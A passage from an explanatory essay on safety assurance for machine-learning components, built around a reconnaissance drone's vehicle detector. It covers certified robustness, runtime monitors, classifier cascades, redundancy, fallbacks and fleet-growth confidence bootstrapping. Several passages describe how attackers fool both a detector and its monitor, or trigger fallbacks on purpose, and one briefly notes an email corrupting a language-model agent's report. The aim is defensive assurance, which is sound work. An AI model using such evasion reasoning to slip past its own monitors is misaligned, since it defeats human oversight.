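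The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness. If the classifier labels a netted truck a hedge in 99 per cent of noisy copies, that wrong answer is certified with a radius of 1.16. An inflatable decoy that looks like a truck is certified as a truck, and a new type of vehicle is certified as whatever the classifier labels it.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Better attacks later broke purification defences that use similar models, but this guarantee does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried, because it comes from the vote over noisy copies. Still, 29 per cent of the photographs had no correct certified answer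 at this radius, which is less than a third of the size of that one-pixel change.

### Monitors during operation

A runtime monitor checks a component while it is in use. It might compare the features of each new picture with those of the training pictures and raise an alarm if the two differ too much, or it might track the surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a self-parking car that calculates a confidence score for the object detector from conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun. This should help in fog at dawn, but the paper's list of conditions does not include people altering the scene. A similar monitor on the drone would presumably still give a high score when the drone passed over a netted truck on a clear day.

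A monitor that flags unfamiliar images might detect the netting, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of netted trucks and 5 per cent of ordinary scenes, and netted trucks appear in 1 per cent of passes. In a day of 200 passes, it would flag about two netted trucks and ten ordinary scenes. Soldiers who find nothing in ten of 12 alarms a day may stop checking them.

Anthropic reduced false alarms by using two filters in sequence. The first uses little computing power and screens every conversation, passing suspicious ones to a more accurate second filter. In one version, about 10 per cent of conversations reached the second filter. The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier generation. The drone's unit could similarly have a second program check the 12 flagged scenes before a soldier does.

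Attackers can also try to deceive the monitor. If nets fool the detector half the time and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses, 5 per cent of netted trucks go unnoticed. If the crews then choose nets that fool both, and the monitor catches only 20 per cent of the detector's misses, 40 per cent go unnoticed. When researchers redesigned umbrella patterns to evade a tracking alarm, the alarm's detections fell even more sharply.

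A monitor's effectiveness also depends on the component it protects. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that it cannot be estimated independently of the particular vehicle. If retraining the component removes the misses that were easy for the monitor to catch, the monitor will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Interventions can also be hard to judge, because when a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, using a model that may be wrong.

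### Limiting the damage

A team can also limit the harm from detector failures, for example by adding sensors with different weaknesses. Vin and colleagues analyse an emergency brake that uses the median of three distance readings, from radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. If the radar reads 20.3 metres, the laser 19.8 and the camera 80, the median is 20.3, so the camera's error does no harm. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee these sensors' accuracy under stated conditions. When both sets of conditions hold, a proof can cover the combined system however badly the camera performs, and testers can concentrate on the remaining conditions, such as rain.

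This protects against a printed pattern that fools only the camera. If the attacker also fires false pulses at the laser, the guarantee no longer holds and the attacker can move the median. The self-parking car has much less protection because its emergency brake relies on the same object detector as the rest of the car. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the brake does not activate. A thermal camera on the drone would help only if the crews' netting didn't also hide the engine's heat.

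The team can also restrict what a component is allowed to do. The drone's software could let the detector add vehicles to a map but never mark a road as clear. The language-model agent could be allowed to write the evening report but not to delete anything from the log. A simple program could then attach the full list of detections to the report. The email about the northern road might still corrupt the agent's summary, but the commander would receive the full list.

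Salako and Muhammad describe a common design in which one channel proposes an action, another checks it, and a selector can switch to a fallback that carries minimal risk. A car's fallback is often to stop, but stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, and Waymo's stalled cars blocked streets in San Francisco. A drone that lands whenever its monitor raises an alarm could give a truck crew a copy of the detector. Attackers may also trigger the fallback on purpose, for example by using checkered tarpaulins once they learn that these send the drone home. The team therefore has to test both whether the fallback works once and what happens when it is used often.

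### Growing the fleet slowly

Some problems will appear only in use, however much a team tests beforehand. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, suggest starting with an evidence-based expectation that a car will meet its safety target, then using operating data to increase confidence. Bishop and colleagues call a similar process "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the process can proceed. Each period without a mishap justifies more operation, as in the gradual approval of aircraft.

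In their simplest version, the assessor has a prior probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The probability of no mishap during the next k times as much operation is then at least the lowest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

With P = 0.92 and k = 5, this is about 95 per cent, so past operation without a mishap supports about five times as much future operation at that level of confidence.

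Suppose five drones have flown for two months without a mishap, such as a missed truck that leads to casualties. This record of ten drone-months supports another 50 drone-months of flying. Five drones would take ten months to fly them, but if the army immediately increased the fleet to 50, they would take only one month. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years and the fleet then grows by ten vehicles a month. The period covered by 95 per cent confidence drops from ten years to ten months. If the fleet grows by only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

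The method works only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, and a single mishap destroys the confidence gained. A complex learned component is also unlikely to be free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore offer the simple version mainly for vehicles in controlled places such as mines, and an approximation for the early use of more complex vehicles. The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that relying on mishap-free exposure alone puts the public at undue risk, and proposes building up the safety case in stages instead.

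Slow growth is even more important when there is an opponent, because the opponent can respond to the growth itself. Five drones may attract little attention, but 50 will give crews a reason to buy nets. The team should therefore repeat its adversarial tests before each expansion and after each update to the detector. Koopman and Wagner note that repeating full road tests for every update would probably cost too much. Vin and colleagues reduce the cost by building the case from separate claims about components, so engineers have to retest only the parts that changed.

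### The drone's assurance case, rebuilt

The team's original top claim was that "the detector is reliable enough for operations". A better one could be: "For the next three months, the unit may use version 2.1 of the detector to decide which roads to search first, in daylight over roads and open fields." Four separate claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Reasons for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
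| Ordinary reliability: the detector misses at most one vehicle in 1,000 when nobody is hiding one. | 3,000 clean passes, and logs showing that the unit flies in similar conditions | A new region or season, or a software update |
| Resistance to a named attacker: fewer than one crew in 20 can hide its truck with an afternoon, 300 euros and no copy of the detector. | 59 recruited crews, none of which succeeded | A captured drone, or ready-made nets on sale |
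| Containment: a missed truck does not lead the unit to treat a road as clear. | A rule that soldiers need a second source to clear a road, and exercises that test it | Soldiers who start to trust an empty map, or a second source that the same netting deceives |
| Response to new attacks: within a week, the unit notices a disguise that hides one truck in five, and stops relying on the detector. | Daily checks against trucks located by other means, and practice drills | Crews that learn which trucks the unit uses for checks |

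Testers can check the containment claim without first finding an attack. During an exercise, they delete some of the detector's marks and watch whether the soldiers still treat the road as dangerous. The check works for any disguise, including those not yet invented.

The response claim depends on how many trucks the unit checks. If a disguise hides one truck in five and the unit makes two independent checks a day, the chance of finding at least one miss within a week is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96 per cent. In that week, a unit that flies over 200 trucks a day will miss about 280. If that is too many, the unit has to check more trucks each day or depend less on the detector.

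Some of the evidence has to come from other organisations. To add the language-model agent to its safety case, the team would need a safety case for the model itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of the most advanced models do not currently make such cases available to customers. The paper also identifies attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a risk. For the drone, such an attack could alter the trial log or the list of trucks that the unit uses for its daily checks.

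If netting still hides half the trucks that use it, some of the 59 crews will escape detection and the resistance claim will fail. The team could then retrain the detector and recruit new crews, or drop the claim. If it dropped the claim, the unit could still use the drone to find vehicles whose crews are not hiding them, but soldiers could not take an empty map as a sign that a road was safe.
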